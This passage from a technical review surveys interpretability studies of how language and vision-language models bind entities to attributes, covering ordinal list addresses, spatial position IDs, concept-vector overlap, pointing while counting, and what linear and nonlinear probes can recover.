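The addresses reflect the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. If Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, Carol is the third person mentioned but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96 percent of cases, questions about such people produced activations closer to the address for their fact than to the address for their position among the names. The order of the facts also mattered more than distance in tokens. When filler made fact order and token distance differ, Qwen's answers followed fact order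 more often, by 72 percentage points. The margin was 59 points in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

### Later addresses crowd together

Any four addresses can differ along at most three dimensions, so the more informative result is that different lists of four facts use the same three. The subspace that Zhou fitted to one set of lists contained 69, 33 and 52 percent of the squared length of the changes in new lists (for Qwen, Gemma and Llama, respectively), compared with 0.1 percent for a random subspace. Eight addresses could differ along seven dimensions, but two directions held 58, 84 and 77 percent of the variation among them.

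Within this space, the addresses form a chain whose links get shorter. In lists of eight facts, the last gap was 0.44 of the first in Qwen, 0.13 in Gemma and 0.25 in Llama. The ordinal vector also became less reliable as the list grew. (These lists used other names and foods than the main test, which lowered the results for four facts.)

| Designated fact selected (percent) | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
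|---|---|---|---|
| Four facts | 75.6 | 48.4 | 20.1 |
| Six facts | 50.4 | 30.2 | 11.0 |
| Eight facts | 33.7 | 21.1 | 7.2 |

The spacing bound from the theory section predicts that an isolated address is easier to reach than a crowded one. Across 54 addresses in the three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour explained 82 percent of the variation in success within each model. But spacing is confounded with order, because the first address is usually the most isolated and the first fact may be easier to reach for other reasons. Separating the two would require moving the addresses without changing the order of the facts.

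To test how the crowding arises, Zhou cut the eight-fact lists short after two, three or more facts and compared the addresses. Except for a slight deviation at the last fact in each shortened list, the addresses hardly depended on the facts that came after. The vectors from the first address to the others kept almost the same direction, and their lengths changed by at most 8 percent.

The model therefore adds each new address further along a chain whose later places are already close together. In the theory section's example, by contrast, the addresses are evenly spaced along a fixed line, and every gap shrinks as the load increases. The chain predicts a different pattern of errors, in which the first fact remains easy to reach in a list of any length while later facts become harder to tell apart. The edits support the first part of this prediction, with a success rate of between 82 and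 95 percent for reaching the first fact in Qwen at all three lengths.

### The number of dimensions

An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most where the two match best. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split this match into parts. They used lists of nine objects in nine boxes. They took one average over query-key pairs in which the box had the same place in the list as the object in the question, and another over pairs in which it had a different place. The difference between the two averages isolates the part of the match that depends on order. They isolated the part that depends on the object's identity with a similar comparison, in which they replaced the object in the question.

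In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that Lee and colleagues examined, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Neither number appeared to depend on the number of objects in the lists. When they swapped the order components of the correct box and another box, some of the attention moved to the other box. Swapping both the order and identity components moved most of it, while swaps in random subspaces had almost no effect.

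If the order code stays at two or three dimensions regardless of list length, longer lists must fit more positions into the same space. The identity code has more dimensions, which is consistent with the sharper lexical mechanism in Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger's edits. These numbers describe single heads, though, and a model could combine several heads that divide the list differently.

The method can also show a mistake before it affects the answer. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the order part gave weight to one wrong box and the identity part gave weight to another.

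Binding becomes more complicated when each entity has several attributes. Suppose Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. To say where Jose lives, a model has to select the right person and the right relation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) fitted a regression that predicts the entity's number and the relation's number from the activation at each attribute, in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. Along the directions the regression found, the attributes form a grid with one cell for each pair of entity and relation.

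The picture of the grid alone is weak evidence, because a regression on two rows of numbers is fitted to find directions that would produce a grid. Editing the activations gives stronger evidence. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui moved the activation at an attribute such as "Berlin" to different points on the grid and asked a question whose answer was that attribute. The model's score for the attribute was highest in the attribute's own cell and fell smoothly with distance from the centre. Shifts along the grid's directions lowered accuracy in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, while random shifts had little or no effect.

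The smooth decline again suggests a continuous code, although the answer switches at the border between two cells. Dai and colleagues also found that attributes lie closer together when their relations have similar meanings, so similar relations could interfere even if they are far apart in the text. Zhou saw a related mistake without any edit, in lists where each person eats one thing and carries another. When asked what a person eats, Qwen sometimes named what that person carries. One would expect this error from landing in the neighbouring cell, but it is not a conjunction error, since the attribute belongs to the right person.

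### Positional encoding and training data change the mix

Many models represent token order with the rotation mentioned above, called rotary encoding (RoPE), in every layer. Some newer designs vary the encoding between layers. In one, half of the layers use RoPE and attend only to a short window of recent tokens, while the other half attend to the whole text and have no positional encoding.

*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) applied the test from *Mixing Mechanisms* to 22 open models and divided the number of positional answers by the combined number of lexical and reflexive ones. This ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 models with RoPE in every layer and at most 0.53 in all nine models with mixed designs. Among answers that fit one of the three mechanisms, the positional share ranged from 65 percent in Qwen2.5-72B to 22 percent in the smallest Gemma 4 model. The two groups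 are barely separated, and the models also differ in their data and training.

A comparison of three small models avoids this problem. Each has 665 million parameters and the same training settings, and they differ only in their attention and positional encoding. The table shows results for the versions trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. All figures except the ratio are percentages.

| Measure | RoPE, full attention | RoPE, half the layers windowed | Half windowed, no encoding in the others |
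|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of positional to other answers | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe for place in the list | 94.9 | 92.7 | 83.9 |
| Right value for one key, when the keys share no words | 96.8 | 82.6 | 76.0 |
| Right value for one key, when they share two of four words | 82.6 | 57.4 | 46.8 |
| Values for several keys at once | 30.5 | 37.9 | 65.7 |

Removing the encoding from the layers that see the whole text halved the ratio and made the place in the list harder to read from the activations. A probe for the object that belonged with each box remained about 99 percent accurate in all three models, so the choice of encoding affects the order code specifically.

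A model's design also seems to affect which mistakes it makes. In the tests with keys, a long text contains several keys, each with a value. The third design was much better at returning the values of several keys but worse at picking out one key among four, especially when the keys shared words. Enouen and Galhotra attribute this to its greater reliance on meaning, which helps a model find everything relevant but not tell similar items apart.

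That can only be part of the explanation, because the second design has the same ratio as the first but shows about 70 percent of the third design's loss on single keys. The short attention windows must therefore cause much of the loss without changing the mix of mechanisms. In the versions trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, the windows accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the loss.

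Training data can determine whether a general mechanism develops. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens, of the form ABA or ABB. To check whether a network represented the roles A and B independently of the tokens, they replaced its average activation for one role with that for the other. With two patterns and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, only 5 percent of answers changed to the other pattern. Increasing the number of patterns to ten raised this to 95 percent, and increasing the vocabulary to 500 or more tokens instead raised it to nearly 100 percent.

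High accuracy did not guarantee such a mechanism. When every token in the training data had a fixed role, the networks were almost perfect on similar data, yet exchanging the roles had almost no effect. Those with a small vocabulary failed when the test reversed the tokens' roles. Li and Webb report that data diversity also determined whether binding labels like Feng and Steinhardt's emerged in an entity-attribute task. Li and Webb also report signs of these labels in networks without attention.

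These findings are compatible with those on positional encoding, because varied data can produce general labels in many architectures while the architecture can still change how much a model relies on order. The findings may also help explain why Ravulapalli and Chadha found such different recall in models of similar size but different training recipes, although nobody has compared the mechanisms in those models.

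The order code takes time to develop. Zhou tested versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during training. After 5 billion tokens, the change in activations between two questions depended on the people they named, not on the order of the facts. After 42 billion tokens, this change reversed when the facts changed places, as the address hypothesis predicts. The model still answered only half of the questions correctly, so a model can have addresses before it can use them well.

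### From edited answers to ordinary mistakes

The order code almost certainly has a causal role, because specific changes to it move the answer to a specific other entity, while random changes of the same size do not. There is also good evidence that its resolution is limited, since models confuse nearby labels and have trouble telling apart positions in the middle of a list. It is less clear whether this limit causes the conjunction errors seen in unedited models.

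In Zhou's eight-fact lists, the average ordinal vector reached the intended fact in only 7 to 34 percent of cases, but the model's own activation for the same question still worked well. The crowded addresses were therefore precise enough when the model computed them for the specific text. A failed transfer is not necessarily a conjunction error, because the failures include unchanged and garbled answers.

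Ordinary wrong answers also give no clear evidence of a crowded order code, since Ravulapalli and Chadha found that errors did not favour pairs next to the correct one. The lexical and reflexive signals may mask the imprecision of the order signal in most questions. When they fail, something other than order may determine which wrong answer the model gives.

None of these experiments identifies a maximum number of pairs that the binding code can hold. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested up to 20 groups and found that the positional mechanism gradually lost precision for groups in the middle, but did not stop working altogether at any load tested. Some other part of the model could still have a fixed number of slots, but the editing results don't require that assumption.

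The evidence also comes mostly from open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and from templated texts. When Zhou embedded the facts in short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, the ordinal vector's success rate fell to 44.5 percent in Qwen, 42.4 percent in Gemma and 14.0 percent in Llama. More natural text may offer better cues than order, or it may spread the addresses differently.

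A more direct test would take questions that a model gets wrong and move the later addresses apart. If crowding causes the errors, this should restore the right answers. If it restored few of them, the order code could still be crowded, but the errors would have to have another cause.

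## Internal causes of conjunction errors in vision-language models

A model can find a fact in a list by its order of mention. Objects in an image have no order of mention, but *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found that open vision-language models use location for the same purpose. The models represent an object's location separately from its appearance, and use the location to look up its colour and shape. Assouel and colleagues call this spatial index a position ID and trace some conjunction errors to it.

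### Finding an object by its location

In their main task, the model has to complete a description of an image that leaves out one object. If the image shows a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, and the text is "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a", the right answer is "green triangle". The models solve this in three stages, each with its own attention heads:

- At the words "red square", ID retrieval heads look up where the red square is.
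- At the last token, ID selection heads choose the location of the object that the text has not described yet.
- Feature retrieval heads then attend to the image tokens at that location and fetch the colour and shape.

In Qwen2-VL, the retrieval heads are mostly in layers 12 to 16, the selection heads in layers 18 and 19, and the feature heads in layers 20 to 27. The activations at the last token fit this sequence. They cluster by the missing object's location at layer 19, regardless of its colour and shape, and by layer 27 they cluster by colour and shape instead.

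To identify the heads, Assouel and colleagues ran the model with the same text on two images, which showed the same two objects in swapped positions. They then copied a single head's output from one run into the other. If that head carries a location, the model should now attend to the wrong location and name the object that the text has already described. They found the retrieval heads by copying at the words for the described object, and the selection heads by copying at the last token. For the feature heads, they kept the locations fixed and changed the missing object's features.

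They also edited the index in realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals. They averaged the heads' outputs separately over images with the target on the left and images with the target on the right, then subtracted one average and added the other. In all seven models and for all three kinds of head, this made the model name the other animal's colour more than 79 percent of the time. These are the best results from a search over the number of heads and the strength of the edit, so they show that the index can control the answer but not how strongly it normally does.

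The index can only work if the image tokens carry matching location labels. An earlier version of the study, *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025), tested this in Qwen2-VL with four coloured shapes. It swapped the location part of two objects' key vectors and prompted the model for the colour of one shape. The model gave the other object's colour in 93 to 99 percent of cases when the swap covered the layers with feature heads. Swaps in earlier layers alone were far less effective.

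The index seems to describe an object's position relative to the other objects rather than its position in the image, at least in the Qwen models. Assouel and colleagues moved a two-by-two group of shapes around a three-by-three grid so that one shape was always at the centre of the image but in a different corner of the group. The activations matched the shape's position in the group more closely than its position in the image. The difference was less clear in the LLaVA models.

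The same indices work in other tasks. Assouel and colleagues inserted average indices from the description task while the model answered questions such as which colour is directly left of a given object. Accuracy improved in all five models that were not already near-perfect. Since the experimenters supplied the right location, the colour must have been available there, and the models had failed to identify that location.

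### Where the location information comes from

The index seems to come mainly from the image encoder. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models three objects in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of another. They swapped image tokens between the left and right sides, using a second image chosen so that the colours stayed in place and only the location information moved. Swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but swapping whole strips of the image, including the background, did.

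Removing the location information from the encoder's output lowered accuracy, but it stayed above the chance level of 33 percent. The language model had built its own index on the objects' tokens in its middle layers, so it has a less effective backup.

The result for the squares' own tokens seems to conflict with the successful edits to objects' key vectors, but differences in method may explain this. Cui and colleagues changed the tokens at one layer at a time, so the unedited background could still supply the original layout afterwards. The key edits covered all the layers in which the model reads features. The experiments also used different questions, which may matter because a model can find a named shape by its appearance but needs the layout to answer a question about what is "to the left of" something.

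Strengthening the encoder's location signal corrects some mistakes on ordinary photographs. Cui and colleagues added directions from their location probes to every image token and asked the models where one object was relative to another. This corrected 40 percent of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54 percent of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10 and 13 percent for random directions. They chose the strength of the edit separately for each question, which inflates the result, but the gains persisted when they chose it on separate data. The errors concerned spatial relations, so it is unclear whether the same edit would reduce mix-ups of colour and shape.

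Location information also passes from the image to the words of the question. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, recorded the activation at an object's name while the object appeared in each cell of a four-by-four grid. They then subtracted the object's average activation, which left a vector for each cell, and these vectors formed an approximate grid. In questions about photographs, editing the name's activation with such vectors reversed the model's preference between "left" and "right" in a median of 64 percent of cases across 11 models. Noise of the same size reversed it in about 29 percent of cases, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the model.

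### Labels shared by image and text

Some questions require a model to connect an object in an image with a fact stated only in words. In *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi showed LLaVA-OneVision-7B an image of a green sphere and a red cube, with the text "The green object contains item P. The red object contains item I." They asked which item the sphere contains. The question doesn't mention the colour, so the model has to link the sphere to "green object" and then to item P.

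They tested whether the sphere's image tokens share a label with "item P", as a name and its country do in Feng and Steinhardt's account. As in that study, they estimated the difference between two labels by averaging, then used it to swap the labels. Without an edit, the model always answered correctly. The table gives its percentage accuracy after each swap.

| Labels exchanged | First object | Second object |
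|---|---|---|
| Objects in the image | 0 | 5 |
| Items in the text | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 95 |
| Colour words in the text | 100 | 100 |

Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The colour words presumably help the model connect each item with its object as it reads the text, but by the time it reaches the question, the item's activation already carries the label.

In these models the image comes before the text, so the sphere's tokens cannot contain anything about item P. The label must therefore originate in the image, and the text must take it from there. The objects were always at fixed places, so the label may simply be the spatial index. Saravanan and colleagues used only two objects per image, so their results do not show how many such labels a model can keep distinct.

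### What happens to the index when objects share features

To connect the index with errors, Assouel and colleagues compared scenes with and without features shared between objects. A three-by-three grid with shared features contained every combination of three colours and three shapes. In the other grid, each of the nine objects had a different colour and a different shape.

Shared features made the activations match the objects' true locations less closely, both at the words describing the objects and at the last token. The index could be blurred, or it could be precise but point to the wrong object on some trials. Either would cause errors, but only a blurred index would suggest that the code itself has limited resolution.

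They then tried to repair the index. For each location, they averaged the selection heads' outputs over successful trials with distinct features. They inserted this average when the missing object was at that location in a scene with shared features. The table shows accuracy in percent and how much of the gap between scenes with distinct and shared features the repair closed.

| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, repaired index | Share of gap closed |
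|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 29 |

The repair leaves the image tokens unchanged and gives the model an index for the object's location, averaged from other scenes. When this corrects an error, the colour and shape were available at that location but the model had failed to select it, so the error is an access failure by the definition used here. The errors that remain are harder to interpret, because the averaged index may be imprecise and the repair cannot fix a fault in the attention heads that retrieve the features.

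Part of the gap may come from how easily a model can find the answer by elimination, rather than from binding. In the scene with distinct features, only one colour and one shape are missing from the text, so a model could find the answer without knowing which colour goes with which shape. With shared features, elimination requires counting, for example noticing that the text lists only two of the three red objects.

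The task also cannot distinguish conjunction errors in which the model describes the wrong object from those in which it recombines the features of two objects. When a scene contains every combination of its colours and shapes, any wrong answer built from those features describes an object in the scene that the text has already listed, so both errors can produce the same answer.

In the 2025 version, Assouel and colleagues made a similar repair in Qwen2-VL by replacing the whole activation at the last token in layer 18. With nine objects, accuracy was 99 percent for distinct features and 89 percent for shared features, and the repair raised the latter to 94 percent. With 16 objects, the corresponding figures were 79, 59 and 70 percent. The repair closed about half the gap in both cases. The drop from 99 to 79 percent does not isolate the effect of load, because the more distinct set of 16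 objects used only nine colours and nine shapes, so some objects shared a feature.

The 2025 version does not establish why shared features degrade the index. The lookup in the first stage is a plausible cause. The words "red square" match the red square best, but they also partly match a red circle and a blue square, so the heads may return a mixture of locations. Two studies of the features themselves are relevant to this explanation.

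### Overlap between concept vectors

Savietto and colleagues measured how similarly models represent different objects. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and 36 objects made from six colours and six shapes. They showed each object alone at 81 positions and averaged the relevant image tokens, which gave a centroid μ_c for the object c. They subtracted the average over all tokens, μ, and scaled the result to length one:

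v_c = (μ_c − μ) / ‖μ_c − μ‖.

Concept vectors for objects that share a colour or a shape were consistently more similar than those for objects that share neither, as a compositional code predicts. If each colour and each shape contributes a vector of equal length, all at right angles to each other, the cosine between "red square" and "red circle" is 0.5, and the cosine between "red square" and "blue triangle" is 0.

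To check that models use these vectors, Savietto and colleagues tried to turn an object A into an object B. They changed every image token h to

h′ = h − (h·v_A) v_A + (h·v_A) v_B.

The product h·v_A measures how strongly the token points in A's direction. The edit removes that amount of A and adds the same amount of B, so tokens unrelated to A hardly change. The edit counted as a success only if the model then reported B and still reported a third object, C, but no longer reported A. The table gives success rates in percent.

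| Source of the vectors | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroids | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |
| Plain probes | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Probes restricted to ten shared directions | 44.2 | 46.8 | 17.9 |

The plain probes detected their object in new images with 98 to 99.9 percent accuracy, yet their directions were almost useless for steering, so the models do not rely on them. The restriction in the last row keeps only as many directions as a compositional code needs for six colours and six shapes, and it helped in all three models.

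Successful steering does not show that the models store "red square" as a unit, because A, B and C shared no features. Under a purely compositional code, the edit that turns a red square into a blue triangle would also replace half the red in a red circle elsewhere in the image. The test did not cover this case. If colour and shape are encoded separately in the same image tokens, the tokens' location can bind them.

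### Does overlap predict errors?

Savietto and colleagues then asked the models whether a particular object, such as a purple heart, was present among 2 to 40 others. For each image, they found the distractor whose concept vector was most similar to the target's, then grouped the images into bins by this similarity. Accuracy fell as similarity rose, with correlations across bins between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent.

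These figures make the relationship look stronger than it is for individual images, because averaging within bins removes most of the variation. Suppose accuracy falls in equal steps from 95 to 75 percent across five equal-sized bins. The correlation across bins is −1, but the correlation between similarity and success on single images is only about −0.2.

Overlap is also confounded with feature sharing. The experimenters controlled the proportion of distractors that shared the target's colour or shape, and sharing a feature makes two concept vectors similar. The correlation therefore confirms that distractors sharing a feature with the target make the search harder, as Campbell and colleagues had found, but it doesn't show that the geometry causes the errors. Showing that would require comparing distractors that share the same number of features with the target but overlap with it to different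 degrees.

The pattern of errors is evidence against the idea that the models only list the features present in an image. A model that did so would find "purple" and "heart" in every image with a purple heart, so it would never miss one. It would make mistakes only when the target was absent and the image contained, say, a purple star and a blue heart. The models missed targets and reported absent ones more often when distractors were similar. The missed targets suggest confusion about which object has which features, or poor vision.

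A second task better separates the geometry of concept vectors from physical similarity. The models saw 4 to 12 coloured squares with letters and had to name the one closest in colour to another square. Savietto and colleagues measured the margin between the model's score for its chosen letter and its scores for the others. This margin correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with how far the chosen colour's concept vector stood out, and at 0.60 to 0.66 with the same measure based on hue. Concept vectors and hue predicted which letter the model chose about equally well. Overlap between concept vectors thus appears to affect a model's confidence, at least for colours, but the task uses only squares and does not require binding colour to shape.

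In lists of words, by contrast, overlap between entities' vectors barely improved predictions of errors based on position. The text study used vectors from entity tokens, while the image study used averages from objects shown alone, so the measurements are not equivalent.

### Attention to objects that share a feature

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) also looked for a compositional code, using 16 objects made from four colours and four letters. They computed the similarity between every pair of objects in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared the resulting matrix with two ideal matrices: a compositional one, in which objects that share one feature have intermediate similarity, and a conjunctive one, in which only identical objects are similar. The model's matrix correlated at 0.93 with the compositional ideal and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

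A purely compositional code would produce about the same second correlation, because the two ideals resemble each other. If the compositional ideal gives objects a similarity of 1, 0.5 or 0 according to whether they share two features, one or none, it correlates at 0.63 with the conjunctive ideal. The second correlation therefore does not by itself show that the code is partly conjunctive. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B matched the compositional ideal less closely (0.83 and 0.62), but still more closely than they matched the conjunctive one (0.56 and 0.46).

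These measurements come from images of single objects, where features can't be mixed up between objects. To study crowded scenes, Haputhanthri and colleagues measured Qwen's attention in images with a target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third its shape, and a third neither. The model attended more to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to those that shared none.

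This fits the idea that a search for a green T partly matches green Ls and red Ts, which would explain how the lookup of locations becomes imprecise. But an efficient search would also concentrate on objects that are green or T-shaped and ignore the rest, so attention to near misses is not in itself an error. To show that this attention causes errors, the experimenters would have to reduce it while leaving everything else unchanged, which they did not do.

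### Pointing at one object at a time

People avoid conjunction errors by attending to objects one by one. A vision-language model can do something similar by writing each object's coordinates before it answers. Molmo-7B, an open model, was trained to point to objects this way, and Haputhanthri and colleagues examined what happens inside it as it counts.

While Molmo writes the coordinates of an object, its attention concentrates on that object, although its training did not directly reward this. The centre of attention matches the written coordinates most closely in layer 19. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates. The attention heads with the largest effect, which they call search heads, are also in layer 19. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads. Preventing a few of them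 from attending to the image greatly reduced the model's accuracy, while blocking random heads did not.

The model also tracks its progress. When the experimenters redirected its attention to an object later in its usual order, it continued from there and skipped the ones in between. When they redirected it to an object it had already counted, it returned to its previous place instead of recounting the later objects.

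Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether pointing to each object improves counting accuracy by training two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images with up to ten objects. One version learned to give the total directly, and the other learned to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour before the total. On images with 11 to 15 objects, the pointing model still counted well, but the direct-answer model's accuracy fell to zero.

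The direct-answer model's zero is less striking than it looks, because no training example had an answer above ten and the model may have learned to give only smaller numbers. The pointing model numbers the objects as it goes and can copy the last number as its total. But numbering alone doesn't explain its success. A version that wrote the same numbered list of shapes and colours, with dots in place of the coordinates, generalised less well, as did one that described each object before giving its coordinates. Pointing worked best when the model gave each object's coordinates before describing it, which is also the order of steps in the spatial index.

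The search task has no unfamiliar answers, because the answer is always true or false. The pointing model and the direct-answer model both trained on scenes of 50 objects with at most one target, and both were nearly perfect on new scenes with one target. When scenes contained more targets, only the pointing model remained accurate. More targets should make it easier to find one, so the direct-answer model had probably learned a shortcut that depended on there being a single target. After training, the pointing model also attended more to the target and much less to the distractors.

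The advantage was smaller on photographs. The pointing model again generalised better to larger numbers of objects, but both kinds of model had trouble even with numbers they saw in training.

*Getting to the Point* (Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a separate comparison of counting methods. Models that wrote coordinates before a count were the most accurate and generalised better to unfamiliar images. Their points matched the objects in more than 94 percent of cases, and the gains came from the spatial information in the coordinates.

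### What the gain from pointing implies

In these models, the image tokens come before the question and do not change while the model writes its answer, so if a model answers correctly after pointing, those tokens must have contained enough information. Huang and colleagues found independent evidence for this when they decoded binding almost perfectly from the full set of spatial tokens in the models they studied. Part of the limit must therefore come from reading many objects in one pass. A model that answers directly has to select and combine everything it needs within a fixed number of layers, whereas pointing lets it deal with one object at a time and keep the results in the text.

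But the pointing model and the direct-answer model have different weights. Haputhanthri and colleagues retrained all of Qwen's weights, so the image tokens may have changed too. Each pointing example also gives the location, colour and shape of every object, whereas a direct-answer example gives only a number. The pointing model may therefore have learned to represent objects better as well as to read them one at a time. The original Qwen model counted very poorly when given the same instructions to point, so the experiment does not show that its image tokens were already good enough.

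Two comparisons avoid this problem because they do not change the model's weights. On Xu and colleagues' photographs, listing the objects before answering reduced misbinding in two of five open models. Repairing the spatial index at the question also recovered some correct answers. These gains are smaller than those from training, but they are better evidence that the model had the information and failed to use it. Training both kinds of model with a frozen image encoder would test this at larger loads.

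A list of coordinates also does not prove that a model inspected the objects one by one. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested models that could tag objects while counting. It notes that a model may place many points at once, before seeing any of them on the image. Accuracy fell as the number of objects grew in every condition, with or without tags. On one set of dot patterns, tagging raised Qwen3-VL-32B's share of exact counts from 60.7 to 68.0 percent, but its average error rose from 1.6 to 17.5 dots because it sometimes kept writing coordinates long after it should have stopped.

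## When a probe finds no binding: absent information or an unsuitable probe

Repairing a model's spatial index corrected some of its answers, so its activations must have contained pairings that it had failed to output. In other studies, a probe trained to read the pairing does no better than its baseline (a probe null), which seems to show that the activations lack the pairing.

A probe can find no binding because the information is absent or because the probe is unsuitable, and scenes with two objects can produce either case. Let object 1 have colour c (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and shape s (+1 for square, −1 for circle), and let object 2 have the opposite colour and shape, −c and −s. Every scene then contains red, blue, a square and a circle, and only the pairing varies. The product cs gives the pairing, with +1 for a red square and a blue circle, and −1 for a red circle and a blue square.

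Suppose the activation contains the two numbers c and s. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of them, and neither number on its own carries information about the pairing, because c is +1 in half the scenes of each kind, and so is s. Standard training therefore drives both weights to zero, and the probe scores 50 percent. A hand-picked threshold can get at most three of the four combinations right. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply entries, computes cs and scores 100 percent.

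Suppose instead that the activation is only the sum of both objects' features. The colours sum to c − c = 0 and the shapes to s − s = 0, so the activation is zero in every scene and no probe can recover the pairing. A linear probe scores 50 percent on this code, the same as on the code that determines the pairing exactly.

The model could also multiply colour and shape within each object before summing over the objects. The sum is then cs + (−c)(−s) = 2cs, which a linear probe can decode. A linear probe therefore tests whether the model has already done this multiplication.

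### How much binding a probe can certify

Huang and colleagues measure binding with the two codes from the first section, the feature code F for the features in a scene and the object code O for the whole objects. The binding information in a representation Z is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z).

H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone looks at Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty left for a reader who makes perfect use of Z. Since nobody has such a reader, Huang and colleagues train a probe that assigns a probability to every possible object code. Its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true code, and

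loss = H(O | Z) + D,

where D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones and is never negative. H(O) minus the loss is therefore a lower bound on I(O; Z). A poor probe can make a representation look emptier than it is, but apart from sampling error no probe can make it look fuller.

They applied this to DINOv2-Large, an image encoder trained without captions. Each image contained 18 different objects that together used six of eight possible colours and six of eight shapes. On the test images, H(O) is 39.9 bits, of which 7.0 specify which colours and shapes are present and 32.9 specify which combinations occur. The table shows the percentage that each probe could read.

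| Probe | Tokens | All binding information | Beyond features, estimated | Beyond features, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary | 14.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Quadratic | Summary | 44.9 | 37.9 | 33.1 |
| Deep network | Summary | 48.5 | 42.4 | 37.5 |
| Attention-based | Spatial | 92.2 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

The estimates "beyond features" come from the identity I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z), and the subtracted term needs its own probe. An imperfect feature probe underestimates I(F; Z), which can make the result too high, while an imperfect object probe can make it too low. The estimates are therefore not guaranteed lower bounds. For the deep network, for example, Huang and colleagues subtracted the feature information found with a quadratic probe. A deep feature probe found 0.3 bits more, which would lower the estimate by the same amount.

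The last column is calculated from the same losses by subtracting all 7.0 bits, as though the features were perfectly readable. This leaves nothing for the linear probe, because the 5.7 bits it read could all have come from the list of features.

A researcher using only linear probes would have concluded that DINOv2's summary token records colours and shapes but almost nothing about how they combine. The quadratic probe recovered at least a third of the missing information from the same vectors, and much of it has the form of the product in the example. Huang and colleagues built a restricted quadratic probe that uses the same weights for "red" in every red object and the same weights for "square" in every square. It had a sixth as many weights as the full quadratic probe, and its loss was only 2.4 bits higher.

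Huang and colleagues also conclude that the summary token contains less than half of the binding information. Probe results give only a lower bound, so this conclusion assumes that the deep network recovers nearly all the information in the token. The deep network has about 46 times as many weights as the quadratic probe but recovered only 1.4 bits more, which supports the assumption. Its loss was also nearly the same on training images (19.9 bits) as on test images (20.6), so more images would probably not have helped it much. However, changing how the probes worked made a larger difference. The probes go through the 64 possible objects one at a time, and each probe receives the correct answers for the earlier objects. Without those answers, the quadratic probe recovered 12.6 bits instead of 17.9 from the same activations.

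Saying that the rest is absent also raises a more general problem. A network is a fixed function of its input. If it never gives scenes with different objects exactly the same vector, a perfect decoder could recover every object code, and I(O; Z) equals H(O) no matter how tangled the vectors are. Exact absence requires something like the cancellation in the example. It is safer to treat 48.5 percent as the share that a probe of this size can extract. That share is also more relevant to the model's later layers, since they are not perfect decoders either.

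The spatial tokens are much easier to read. For each possible object, the attention-based probe averages the tokens, weighted by how well each matches a learned query, and applies a quadratic readout to the average. When the object is in the image, the largest weight almost always falls on its patch. The probe can therefore read the object's colour and shape from one location instead of having to separate 18 superposed objects. A language model that receives these tokens could use its own attention in the same way, although the probe's success does not show that it does.

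### Pairings that CLIP encodes but does not match

CLIP's matching scores look like those of a system without binding. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh gave CLIP computer-generated images of two objects, each with a correct caption and a caption that swapped the objects' colours. On three sets of scenes, CLIP chose the correct caption 50 to 56 percent of the time.

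They then left out the matching and trained linear probes separately on the image vectors and the caption vectors. Each probe predicted the colour, or a similar attribute, of one kind of object, such as the cube. Accuracy on held-out scenes was 95 to 99 percent for images and 99 to 100 percent for captions.

The right comparison for these scores is the present-set baseline of 50 percent, not the random baseline of 12 or 25 percent that the study uses. A control experiment gives even higher baselines. Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to recognise all the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects. Linear probes still reached 66 percent on the image vectors and 85 percent on the caption vectors. The evidence that CLIP's own training produces binding in captions is therefore the gap between 85 and 100 percent.

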